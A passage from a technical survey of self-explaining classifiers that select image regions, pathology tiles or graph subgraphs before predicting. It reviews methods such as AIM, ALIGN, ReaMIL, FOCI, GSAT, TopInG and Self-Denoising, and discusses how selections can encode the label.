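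Alshami and colleagues also tried a version that instead masked each stage on the way up and passed only the masked features to the next. Its masks tended to stay fully open, and accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 88.7 to 84.0 percent. With the backward pathway, the masks became sparse without a size penalty. The researchers still added a penalty for datasets with misleading backgrounds, lowering the target share of open cells during training from 100 percent to 35 or 25 percent.

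The table shows results for one configuration with a 25 percent target. The pointing score is the share of a Grad-CAM heatmap that lies on the object. In Waterbirds-100, every training photograph shows either a water bird against water or a land bird against land. TravelingBirds changes the backgrounds of bird species between training and testing.

| | Accuracy without AIM (%) | With AIM (%) | Pointing score without AIM | With AIM |
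|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95, worst group | 81.6 | 92.7 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| Waterbirds-100, worst group | 39.6 | 74.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 |

AIM clearly makes the classifier less dependent on backgrounds, but the evidence for its explanations is weaker. On Waterbirds-100, accuracy rose by 34 points while the pointing score hardly changed. That score also measures Grad-CAM heatmaps, which are post-hoc explanations, rather than AIM's own masks. Alshami and colleagues say of the mask and the prediction that "what you see causes what you get", but users see grid cells laid over the photograph. Because AIM applies its masks late in the network, the cells over the bird can still contain information about the water.

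### ALIGN: a mask that guides the classifier

Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, published in 2026, also train a mask network and a classifier together, but their classifier always receives the whole image. In their method, ALIGN, the mask only guides training. The two networks take turns. While the classifier stays fixed, the mask network learns a soft mask *M* that maximises the difference

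$$f_y(x\odot M)-f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big),$$

which is the probability of the correct class on the highlighted part minus its probability on the complement. Penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains to predict the label from the full image and, in addition, to make its Grad-CAM heatmap resemble the mask.

Earlier methods of this kind took their masks from human annotators or from general segmentation models. Hong and colleagues compared their learned masks with those of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in any picture but doesn't identify which ones matter for the task. On photographs of wild animals from one camera location in the Terra Incognita dataset, training with the segmentation masks gave 80.0 percent accuracy, compared with 83.6 percent for ALIGN and 77.9 percent for an ordinary classifier.

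The benefit isn't consistent. At another of the four camera locations, ALIGN reached 72.5 percent, below both the ordinary classifier (76.4 percent) and the same method without the heatmap term (74.9 percent). Results were also mixed when the test photographs came from a different collection than the training photographs. After training on LabelMe, ALIGN correctly classified 96.6 percent of Caltech101 images, compared with 90.0 percent for the ordinary classifier. After training on SUN09, ALIGN scored 65.8 percent and the ordinary classifier 73.4 percent.

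ALIGN predicts without applying its mask, so the mask is not a rationale in the select-then-predict sense. A Grad-CAM heatmap on the animal does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the surroundings, because Grad-CAM summarises a late layer whose features may already include information from them. ALIGN may well produce a better classifier, but its explanations need the same checks as any other post-hoc explanation.

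### ReaMIL: selecting tiles from pathology slides

A scanned slide of tissue can have billions of pixels, and usually only the slide as a whole has a label, such as the type of tumour. Classifiers therefore use multiple instance learning: they cut the slide into thousands of small tiles, compute a feature vector for each and combine the vectors into one prediction. Tiles are natural units to select, and a pathologist could review a handful of selected tiles instead of the entire slide. Many systems already display the weight that the classifier's attention layer gives each tile, but the training objective doesn't require the highly weighted tiles to be sufficient for the prediction.

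Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, add a small selector to TransMIL, a transformer that combines tile features. It assigns each tile *i* a soft gate *zᵢ* between 0 and 1. The transformer processes three versions of the slide: all tiles, a "keep" version with each feature vector multiplied by *zᵢ*, and a "drop" version with each multiplied by 1 − *zᵢ*. With *p* for the probability of the correct class, the training loss is

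$$L_{\text{full}}+\lambda_1\big[L_{\text{keep}}+\max(\tau-p_{\text{keep}},0)\big]+\lambda_2\max(p_{\text{drop}}-\beta,0)+\lambda_3L_{\text{spread}}+\lambda_4\bar z$$

*L*₍full₎ and *L*₍keep₎ are ordinary classification losses. The term with τ encourages a confident prediction from the kept tiles, and the term with β penalizes evidence for the correct class in the remaining tiles. *L*₍spread₎ measures how far the selected tiles lie from their common centre, and *z̄* is the average gate value.

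Jung and colleagues tested ReaMIL on slides of lung, breast and prostate tissue, with two classes for each tissue. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the probability that the classifier ranks a random slide from one class above a random slide from the other. Adding the selector raised AUC from 0.969 to 0.983 on the lung slides and by less than 0.01 on the other two sets. To measure the size of the rationale, they revealed tiles in order of their selection scores until the predicted probability of the correct class reached 90 percent. This took an average of 8.2 tiles for lung, 16.0 for breast and 7.2 for prostate. The average lung slide has about 6,000 tiles.

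All the loss terms seem necessary. Removing any one of the sufficiency, exclusion or spread terms raised the average gate on lung slides from 0.002 to at least 0.85, so the model selected nearly everything.

In the lung slides, the tissue outside the few selected tiles still contains evidence of the tumour type. The average probability of the correct class was 0.000 on the drop version, which Jung and colleagues take as confirmation that the selected tiles contain the diagnostic signal. But the average gate was 0.002, so the drop version is almost the entire slide. A classifier whose input held no information about the label would give the correct one of two equally common classes an average probability of 0.5. An average of 0.000 is possible only if the input still reveals the label. The transformer, which was also trained on the exclusion term, has evidently learned to give the opposite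 answer when the selected tiles are missing, so those tiles are necessary for this model's prediction.

### FOCI: reading a rationale from a frozen classifier

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, takes a post-hoc approach, training only a selector, called FOCI, and leaving the slide classifier frozen. The losses are nearly the same as ReaMIL's, but the main version of FOCI keeps exactly 32 tiles in training, using a hard mask and the straight-through estimator. Because the classifier is frozen, its predictions on full slides stay the same and it can't adapt to the selector. In a pilot run on lung slides, joint training lowered AUC by more than 15 points within two epochs. ReaMIL had trained both parts together without such a drop, so the success of joint training evidently depends on details of the setup.

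The paper asks whether a classifier's prediction can be recovered from a few tiles at all, and compares FOCI's ranking of the tiles with the classifier's own. For most classifiers, the latter comes from their attention weights. TransMIL has no such ranking, so Jung and colleagues used the similarity between each tile's vector and the vector for the whole slide. They define a selection headroom index:

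$$\mathrm{SHI}=\frac{K_{\text{own}}-K_{\text{FOCI}}}{K_{\text{own}}}$$

*K* is the average number of tiles a classifier needs to reach 90 percent confidence in the correct class, counting only slides that reach it. On lung slides, TransMIL needed 7.3 tiles with its own ranking and 3.2 with FOCI's, which gives an index of 0.56. A negative index means the classifier needs more tiles with FOCI's ranking than with its own.

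Results across three datasets and seven classifiers varied greatly with the architecture. The average index was 0.41 for TransMIL, 0.47 for ACMIL, which has several attention branches, and negative for the other five. ABMIL, a simple attention model, already needed only about 1.1 tiles on breast slides, so FOCI had almost no room to improve and increased the number to about three. This makes ReaMIL's small rationales less impressive, since an ordinary attention model can reach high confidence with even fewer tiles.

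The number of tiles needed varied widely between slides, which the averages don't show. A single tile was enough for 90 percent confidence on one lung slide, but TransMIL needed 103 on another, whose tissue lay in several separate fragments.

Jung and colleagues also gave TransMIL only a small selection of tiles from each slide and measured the AUC of its predictions. The full slide here means up to 1,024 tiles that a preliminary filter kept. The adaptive version selects 3 percent of the tiles, with a minimum of 16.

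| AUC | Full slide | 32 random tiles | 32 tiles from FOCI | FOCI, adaptive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.963 |
| Breast | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.907 |
| Prostate | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.934 |

On lung slides, random tiles did better than the ones FOCI selected. The evidence for the tumour type is apparently so widespread that almost any 32 tiles show it. A small sufficient set is then easy to find, and its sufficiency is weak evidence that the selector has identified anything special. FOCI had a clear advantage only on breast slides, and only with the adaptive number of tiles.

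Jung and colleagues call the selected tiles candidate rationales for the classifier and don't claim that a pathologist could make a diagnosis from them. Informal feedback from pathologists suggested that they don't review slides by judging isolated tiles, so the paper shows each selection within the surrounding tissue.

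## Graph classifiers that select a subgraph before they predict

Limiting the share of the input that a selector shows can work for images, but it suits graphs badly. Miao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether a molecule dissolves in water. The groups of atoms that make a molecule soluble, such as –OH and –NH₂, are small and similar in size, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms. A limit of three bonds would cut up the large group, while a limit of twelve would add irrelevant bonds to the chlorine atom. Requiring the selected subgraph to be connected causes another problem, because groups in different parts of the molecule may determine the label together.

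### Limiting information instead of size

The graph information bottleneck limits how much information the subgraph carries and sets no limit on its size:

$$\max_{G_S}\ I(G_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(G_S;G)\le\gamma$$

*G* is the whole graph, *G_S* the selected subgraph and *Y* the label. *I(G_S; Y)* measures how much the subgraph reveals about the label, and *I(G_S; G)* measures how much it reveals about the whole graph. Both are zero if the selector returns the same subgraph for every input, and as large as possible if it returns the whole graph. Training replaces the fixed limit γ with a weight β and minimises −*I(G_S; Y)* + β*I(G_S; G)*.

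IB-subgraph was an early method of this kind. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes a generator that compresses the graph into a subgraph and a GNN that predicts the label from that subgraph alone, trained together on a prediction term and a compression term. Miao and colleagues object that the generator is deterministic, so a given graph always yields the same subgraph. *I(G_S; G)* then equals the entropy of *G_S*, which measures how varied the selected subgraphs are across the dataset. There are fewer possible small subgraphs than large ones, so the method again tends to select small ones.

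### GSAT step by step

GSAT limits information by adding randomness. A GNN first computes a vector for every node. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two endpoints and outputs a probability *p*. During training, GSAT uses Gumbel-softmax to keep each edge with probability *p*. The same GNN then runs again on the remaining edges, and a separate output layer predicts the label.

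Neither mutual information is practical to compute exactly, so GSAT trains on a bound for each. For the label, the bound is

$$I(G_S;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big]+H(Y),$$

where *P_θ* is the predictor. *H(Y)* is fixed by the data, so the model can raise this bound only by predicting better, as in L2X. For the graph, the bound is

$$I(G_S;G)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\big].$$

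*P_φ* is the selector's distribution over subgraphs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far this distribution is from a reference distribution *Q*. The bound holds for any *Q*, and GSAT uses one that keeps every edge with the same probability *r*. Because the selector draws each edge independently, the divergence splits into a sum over edges. Leaving out a constant that training can't change, the loss is

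$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{(u,v)\in E}p_{uv}\ln\frac{p_{uv}}{r}+(1-p_{uv})\ln\frac{1-p_{uv}}{1-r}\Big].$$

Miao and colleagues use *r* = 0.7 by default. The penalty for one edge is then:

| Probability of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The penalty is zero when the model keeps an edge with probability 0.7. It rises to ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 if the model always keeps the edge, and to ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 if it always removes it. The probability for an edge that doesn't affect the prediction therefore settles at 0.7, while the probability for one that helps the prediction moves towards 1.

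Suppose half the graphs in a dataset contain a particular edge, and the label is positive for exactly those graphs. If the selector keeps the edge with probability 0.7, the predictor can't distinguish graphs that lack the edge from those where it was randomly dropped. Its average loss is therefore at least 0.35. Raising the probability to 1 removes this loss but adds a penalty of 0.36 for each graph with the edge, or 0.18 on average across the dataset. With β = 1, this lowers the total of loss and penalty.

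### What a GSAT score means

In GSAT with the default setting, a score of 0.7 means that the model does not distinguish the edge from any other, whereas in most masks it would suggest a fairly important edge. A threshold of 0.5 would select nearly the whole graph. Miao and colleagues recommend ranking the edges by score and showing the highest ones, so the user has to decide how many to show.

The complement also reaches the predictor during training, with seven in ten of its edges present in each pass on average. Any single edge in it is therefore unreliable evidence, but the predictor can still use properties of the whole graph. If each edge is kept with probability 0.7, a graph with 100 edges keeps about 70, give or take 5, and a graph with 50 keeps about 35, give or take 3. A predictor could easily tell these graphs apart by size without any edge's probability rising above 0.7, and the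 edge ranking would then show nothing about the reason for the label.

When Miao and colleagues replaced the random draws with fixed edge weights on Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset described below, the explanation AUC fell from 79.8 to 59.6. It fell to 66.0 when they kept the randomness but removed the penalty. A later layer can scale a fixed weight of 0.7 back up, but it can't recover an edge that is missing from a draw. GSAT's penalty also gave better explanations than an ordinary size penalty, even after Miao and colleagues tuned the size penalty. The best values of *r* were usually between 0.5 and 0.9. Values near 0, which push the model towards sparse subgraphs, often gave worse or less stable results.

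### Accuracy and agreement with annotations

Each graph in Spurious-Motif contains a cycle, a house or a shape called a crane, and this shape alone determines the graph's label. The shape is attached to a base, which is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In training, a shape appears with its matching base with probability *b*, so a model can learn to predict the label from the base instead. In testing, shapes and bases are paired at random. MolHIV contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV replication, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences represented as graphs of words and labelled by sentiment.

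The table shows accuracy in percent, except for MolHIV, which uses AUC. Miao and colleagues tried GSAT with two architectures, GIN and the more expressive PNA. The last two columns give the explanation AUC where annotations exist.

| | GIN | GIN with GSAT | PNA | PNA with GSAT | Explanation AUC, GIN with GSAT | Explanation AUC, PNA with GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | 76.7 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 80.2 | – | – |
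| Graph-SST2 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 80.9 | – | – |
| MNIST-75sp | 95.7 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 94.0 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.5 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 78.5 | 83.3 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.7 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 74.1 | 86.9 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.9 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 61.4 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 88.7 |

GSAT lowers accuracy slightly or not at all on the first three datasets. On Spurious-Motif, it improves GIN's accuracy but not always PNA's. With PNA and *b* = 0.9, it ranks the correct shape's edges best of all but classifies fewer graphs correctly than PNA alone, so finding the annotated edges evidently doesn't guarantee accurate classification.

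GSAT's nearly perfect explanation AUC on MUTAG, given earlier, was measured only on mutagenic molecules with a nitro or amino group, because only these have annotations. The score doesn't measure what GSAT selects in harmless molecules or in mutagenic ones without either group.

In their work on the logic of these explanations, Azzolin and colleagues measured a slightly larger drop in accuracy. GSAT scored 79 percent on MUTAG and 86 percent on Graph-SST2, compared with 81 and 88 percent for GIN alone, but it scored two points higher than GIN on MNIST-75sp.

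### When a class has more than one rationale

Miao and colleagues prove that the information bottleneck selects the right subgraph under certain conditions. They rewrite the objective as

$$(1-\beta)\,I(Y;G)-(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y\mid G_S)-\beta\,I(G;G_S\mid Y).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the selection. The second penalizes leaving information about the label out of the subgraph, and the third penalizes including information beyond the label. If β is between 0 and 1 and both penalty terms are zero, no other selection can do better.

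The third penalty is zero only if the label determines the selected subgraph. The proof therefore assumes a one-to-one match between rationales and labels, apart from random noise. The solubility example breaks this assumption because –OH and –NH₂ both make a molecule soluble. Suppose a dataset has two classes, each with two possible shapes, and all four shapes are equally common. The correct shape gives one bit of information about the label and two bits about the graph, so its value is 1 − 2β. With β = 0.6 this is −0.2, which is worse than the value of 0 for selecting nothing.

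### GMT: averaging over subgraphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, raise a different objection, which concerns what the predictor computes. Edge probabilities define a distribution over subgraphs, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them:

$$F(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq E} f(S)\prod_{e\in S}p_e\prod_{e\notin S}(1-p_e)$$

Here *f(S)* is the prediction when exactly the edges in *S* are present. This average is called the multilinear extension of *f*. Many models instead run the predictor once on a graph whose edges are weighted by their probabilities, and Chen and colleagues argue that this approximates the average poorly.

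Soft weights and hard subgraphs can give different results even with one edge. Suppose node A sends the value 1 to node B along an edge with *p* = 0.7, and B sends it back in the next round. With a soft weight, the value shrinks twice and A receives 0.49. With hard subgraphs, A receives the full value 70 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average is 0.7. Nonlinear functions add further errors. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when all three edges of a triangle are present and 0 otherwise. If each edge has a probability of 0.7, the neuron's average output over subgraphs is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. A typical neuron of this kind adds the three edge weights, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, which gives only 0.1 on the soft graph.

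Training on such a graph can favour edge scores that work well as soft weights but don't identify the right subgraph. GSAT's random draws reduce the problem during training, but Gumbel-softmax samples are still partly soft. Chen and colleagues propose GMT, the graph multilinear net, an architecture designed to approximate the average more closely. In principle, a model can also estimate the average by drawing several hard subgraphs and averaging the predictions, which requires one pass per subgraph.

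### TopInG: a gap in the order of the edges

*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which graphs of the same class have different rationales. Its model scores each edge and builds the graph by adding edges from the highest score to the lowest. As it does so, it records when separate pieces join and when cycles form, which is called persistent homology.

In the four-node graph from the first section, suppose the edges of the triangle score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the edge to D scores 0.2. The first two edges join A, B and C, the third closes a cycle, and D joins only much later. The large gap between 0.8 and 0.2 separates the triangle, as the rationale, from the rest. TopInG encourages such a separation by minimising

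$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{ce}}\big]-\alpha\,d_{\text{topo}},$$

where *L*₍ce₎ is the classification loss and *d*₍topo₎ measures how much the records of the rationales differ from those of the complements across the dataset. Computing this distance exactly is too hard, so TopInG uses a lower bound based on eight learned summaries of each record. A further penalty pulls the edge scores towards two clusters, centred on 0.25 and 0.75. GSAT has only the single value *r*, and Xin and colleagues note that its scores can all collapse to *r* without careful tuning.

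The correct rationale is provably the unique best solution if it has fewer edges than its complement and no part of it can be removed without losing information about the label. The proof doesn't require graphs of one class to share a rationale. But the size condition can fail for a small molecule in which one functional group contains most of the bonds.

The table gives explanation AUCs from their experiments, which included the post-hoc method MAGE and GMT-lin, a version of GMT. In BA-HouseOrGrid, either a house or a grid can be the reason for the label. Benzene contains molecules labelled by whether they have a benzene ring. The CINPP architecture also passes messages through larger structures such as rings.

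| | BA-2Motifs | Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.9 | BA-HouseOrGrid | MUTAG | Benzene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 79.8 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| GSAT, GIN | 98.9 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 99.4 | 91.6 |
| GMT-lin, GIN | 97.7 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 83.9 |
| TopInG, GIN | 99.6 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| GSAT, CINPP | 91.1 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 97.3 | 95.4 |
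| GMT-lin, CINPP | 91.0 | 83.2 | 76.4 | 67.9 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| TopInG, CINPP | 100.0 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

TopInG does best on most of these datasets, but much of its lead depends on CINPP. With GIN, it falls behind MAGE on BA-HouseOrGrid and MUTAG. MAGE's results weaken Miao and colleagues' argument that post-hoc methods are inferior in principle, since MAGE beat every jointly trained model with GIN on BA-HouseOrGrid. GMT-lin beat GSAT on only three of the eight datasets Xin and colleagues tested with GIN, so a theoretically better approximation didn't reliably produce better explanations. They used the recommended settings for the competing methods, which may not suit every dataset.

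On MUTAG, TopInG with GIN was also less accurate than GSAT, with 94.2 percent against 98.3 percent. Its largest gain over GSAT was on Spurious-Motif with CINPP and *b* = 0.9, where its accuracy was 77.7 percent and GSAT's was 65.9 percent.

TopInG's classifier receives the topological records of both the rationale and its complement, so the selected subgraph isn't the only evidence it can use. The explanation AUC can also be high when predictions are poor. When Xin and colleagues removed the penalty that forms two clusters, accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell from 100 to 53.5 percent, hardly better than guessing, but the explanation AUC was still 93.2.

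### Minimal explanations and prime implicants

Even a model that trains perfectly may select a subgraph that is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues examine what such a subgraph means in logical terms. They define a minimal explanation as the smallest subgraph to which the classifier gives the same label as the whole graph.

They show that several training losses favour exactly these subgraphs. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) introduced one of the models they analyse, GISST, which learns importance probabilities for edges and node features and favours sparse selections. Azzolin and colleagues' own SMGNN uses a similar size penalty but scores edges with a GNN, whereas GISST's selector ignores the structure of the graph. SMGNN minimises

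$$L_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,\frac{|G_S|}{|G|},$$

where |*G_S*| is the sum of the edge scores and |*G*| is the number of edges in the graph.

GSAT's loss has a different form, but most of the difference disappears under idealised conditions. Azzolin and colleagues assume that the classifier is always right and that every GSAT edge has a score of either 1 or *r*. Edges scored *r* add nothing to the penalty and edges scored 1 add ln(1/*r*) each. So although GSAT has no fixed size limit, its penalty is 0.36 times the number of selected edges when *r* = 0.7. The same analysis covers GMT. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. Azzolin and colleagues also showed in 2026 that the losses have optimal solutions in which the subgraph is unrelated to the model's reasons.

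A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation: a subgraph that keeps the label the same whatever other parts of the original graph are added to it, and that contains no smaller subgraph with this property. The difference matters for two simple classifiers that both label a triangle positive. One labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and the other does so if every node has at least one edge.

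| Classifier | Minimal explanation for a triangle | Prime implicant for a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | One edge | One edge |
| Every node has an edge | One edge | Two edges |

A single edge with its two endpoints satisfies the second rule, so it is a minimal explanation. But adding the third node without its edges isolates that node and makes the label negative. Two edges touch all three nodes, so the label stays positive whatever else is added. A user who saw only minimal explanations for positive graphs couldn't tell these classifiers apart, even after looking at every graph that both label positive.

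Minimal explanations can be even more confusing for negative labels. Suppose a graph has three nodes, only two of which are connected. The second classifier rejects it because the third node is isolated, and a user would expect the explanation to show that node. But any single node is isolated once it is cut out of the graph, so each of the three is an equally good minimal explanation.

The two kinds of explanation agree for positive labels when the classifier detects whether a pattern is present, such as a house, a star or a nitro group. Once the pattern is there, adding more of the graph can't remove it. Many of the tasks used to test self-explainable GNNs are of this kind, which may make the models look more informative than they would be on other tasks.

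Prime implicants aren't always practical. If a classifier's rule is that every node must have an edge, the explanation for a graph with 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. In general, finding and checking them requires testing the model on all possible subgraphs, whose number doubles with each added edge.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore suggest using subgraphs only where they suit the task. Their dual-channel GNN combines a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear model that adds up the features of all nodes, and it learns how much to use each. In one of their test datasets, the task is to predict whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. A single red node would be a minimal explanation for "red", although the label actually depends on comparing the two totals. The model learned to use the linear part for this task, and that part's weights revealed the rule. Switching that part off reduced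 accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

On a second dataset, a positive label requires both a cycle and at least two red nodes. The dual-channel version of SMGNN used both parts and reached 93 percent accuracy on graphs larger than those in training, compared with 55 percent for SMGNN alone. But on one test with unfamiliar graphs, where the label depended only on a shape, the dual-channel version scored 43 percent and SMGNN alone scored 62 percent.

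### Redundant edges and disagreement between runs

Trained models often select more than the smallest sufficient subgraph, even though these losses favour it in theory. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that models trained from different random starting points give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this inconsistency to redundant edges that remain in the explanation because the penalty is too weak.

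*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reasons for the weak penalty. All the graphs in a dataset share the same penalty weight, even though the graphs differ. Researchers also usually choose that weight by validation accuracy, which may not change when the explanation includes a few extra edges.

Redundant edges can make two models' explanations look different even when both contain the same evidence. If two models both select a six-edge house and each adds six edges that the other doesn't, their explanations share only six of the 18 edges selected. A user without annotations can't tell from either explanation alone which six matter.

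Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate, but an ensemble reduces its effects. This method compares the explanations from several independently trained models and treats edges on which the explanations differ as unreliable. Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one.

### Running the selector on its own output

A single model's explanations can also be inconsistent. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fed a model's explanation back into the same model and compared the new explanation with the first. The edge scores often changed, mostly outside the annotated pattern.

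The immediate cause is message passing. Dropping one edge also changes the values of nodes elsewhere, as in the four-node graph, so a selector that scores edges from the values of their endpoints may give a remaining edge a different score on the second run.

To reduce such changes, Tai and colleagues train a model as usual, then freeze its encoder and fine-tune the selector and predictor with an extra loss equal to the difference between the first and second explanations. In an example with five independently trained models, the explanations became more alike and closer to the annotations.

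They argue that a faithful explanation should be self-consistent, because if a subgraph contains everything the prediction depends on, a selector given only that subgraph should select it again. But a self-consistent explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since a selector that always picked the same kind of irrelevant edge would also be self-consistent.

The later paper by Tai and colleagues uses the inconsistency to correct explanations without retraining. It proposes that the model assigns some edges a stable high score and others a stable low score, while the scores of the remaining edges depend mainly on their surroundings. The method, Self-Denoising, lowers the score *m* of any edge whose score changes by Δ on the second run:

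$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

Suppose η is 2, an important edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, and an unimportant one scores 0.85 and then 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.77 and 0.17, so the important edge now ranks first.

Tai and colleagues tested Self-Denoising on four types of model, including GSAT and SMGNN, and four datasets. The explanation AUC rose in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 points. On Benzene, GSAT's AUC rose from 90.7 to 92.2. Changes in fidelity were mixed, possibly because the corrected scores give the predictor unfamiliar inputs. Retraining only the final classifier on the corrected explanations raised accuracy in every case. Self-Denoising adds 4 to 6 percent to the computation. Combining it with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone.

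A stronger size penalty during training can also remove redundant edges, but only up to a point. SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs stayed around 95 to 97 percent under weaker penalties but dropped to 81 percent under the strongest. At that setting, the scores of important edges also depended on their surroundings, so the scores no longer consistently indicated which edges mattered.

Self-Denoising cannot detect whether the predictor uses a bond, because the stability of a score depends only on the selector. A selector that scored each bond purely by the two chemical elements it joins would give the same scores on every run, regardless of which bonds the predictor used.

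## Selections that pass the label to the predictor

A predictor that receives only the selected part of an input can also detect which part the selector chose. Jethani and colleagues showed how much that choice can reveal by training L2X to select a single pixel from each image in MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The predictor still classified 96.0 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received all 784 pixels.

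The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. But the selector sees the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and encode it in the pixel's position. For instance, it could reserve one area of the image for 0s and another for 1s. A user would learn nothing from the highlighted pixel about how the model recognises digits. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a classifier trained on randomly masked digits, it was right only 11.4 percent of the time, about the level of guessing.

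### Why the joint objective favours a code

Jethani and colleagues proved that this behaviour is optimal under the joint objective. At the optimum, the selector picks at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with every feature selected.

The proof relies on the fact that *D* features allow *D* + 1 masks that keep at most one feature, so the selector can give each of up to *D* + 1 classes its own mask. The predictor learns which class each mask stands for and assigns the correct label a probability of 1. Selecting a second feature can't improve the prediction and would only add to the penalty. Since no single pixel determines a digit, the optimal selector for MNIST must encode the label in its choice of mask.

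Selecting a few more features allows the selection to encode much more information. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities, such as 70 percent for a 4 and 30 percent for a 9. Jethani and colleagues use such codes to extend the result to uncertain labels. Using superpixels doesn't prevent the selection from encoding the label, because 100 regions give 5,051 masks with at most two regions, and ImageNet has only a thousand classes.

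The result describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. The proof also assumes that the filler value never occurs in the data, so the predictor's input always shows which features the selector kept.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

A selector can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call this a control-flow feature and give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If its level is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict the outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can read the troponin level and then show only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor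 learns that a heart scan appears only when troponin is abnormal, so it doesn't need the level itself. A user would see the scan and conclude that troponin played no part.

A second proof shows that the joint objective favours omitting the control-flow feature whenever the data follow a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The selected set already reveals the branch, so showing the control-flow feature as well would only increase the penalty.

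Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas produces the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature in 24 to 62 percent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 percent, although it mattered in all of them. These omissions could not be detected from accuracy. On the first dataset, INVASE predicted the correct label 71.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a method that always selected the eleventh feature.

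### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover both problems with one definition. An explanation consists of the set of selected features, *v*, and their values, *a*. Let *E_v* be 1 if the selector chose the set *v* and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

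$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a.$$

In words, someone who already knows the values of the selected features can still learn something about the label from the fact that the selector chose them. For an explanation that doesn't encode, that fact makes no difference:

$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)=q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, each set by a fair coin flip. If *c* is 1, the label *y* copies *a* with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. If *c* is 0, *y* copies *b* in the same way. The selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, and it never shows *c*.

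Suppose the selector shows that *a* is 1. Given this value alone, *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The probability that *y* is 1 is 0.9 if *c* is 1 and 0.5 if *c* is 0, because *y* then depends on *b*. This averages to 0.7. But the selector shows *a* only when *c* is 1, so the probability given the selection is 0.9.

| What is known | Probability that *y* = 1 |
|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 0.7 |
| *a* = 1, and the selector chose *a* | 0.9 |
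| *a* = 1, and the selector chose *b* | 0.5 |

If the selector also showed *c*, the displayed values would give a probability of 0.9 by themselves, and the explanation would no longer encode. But *c* alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so a method that scored features one at a time would treat it as irrelevant.

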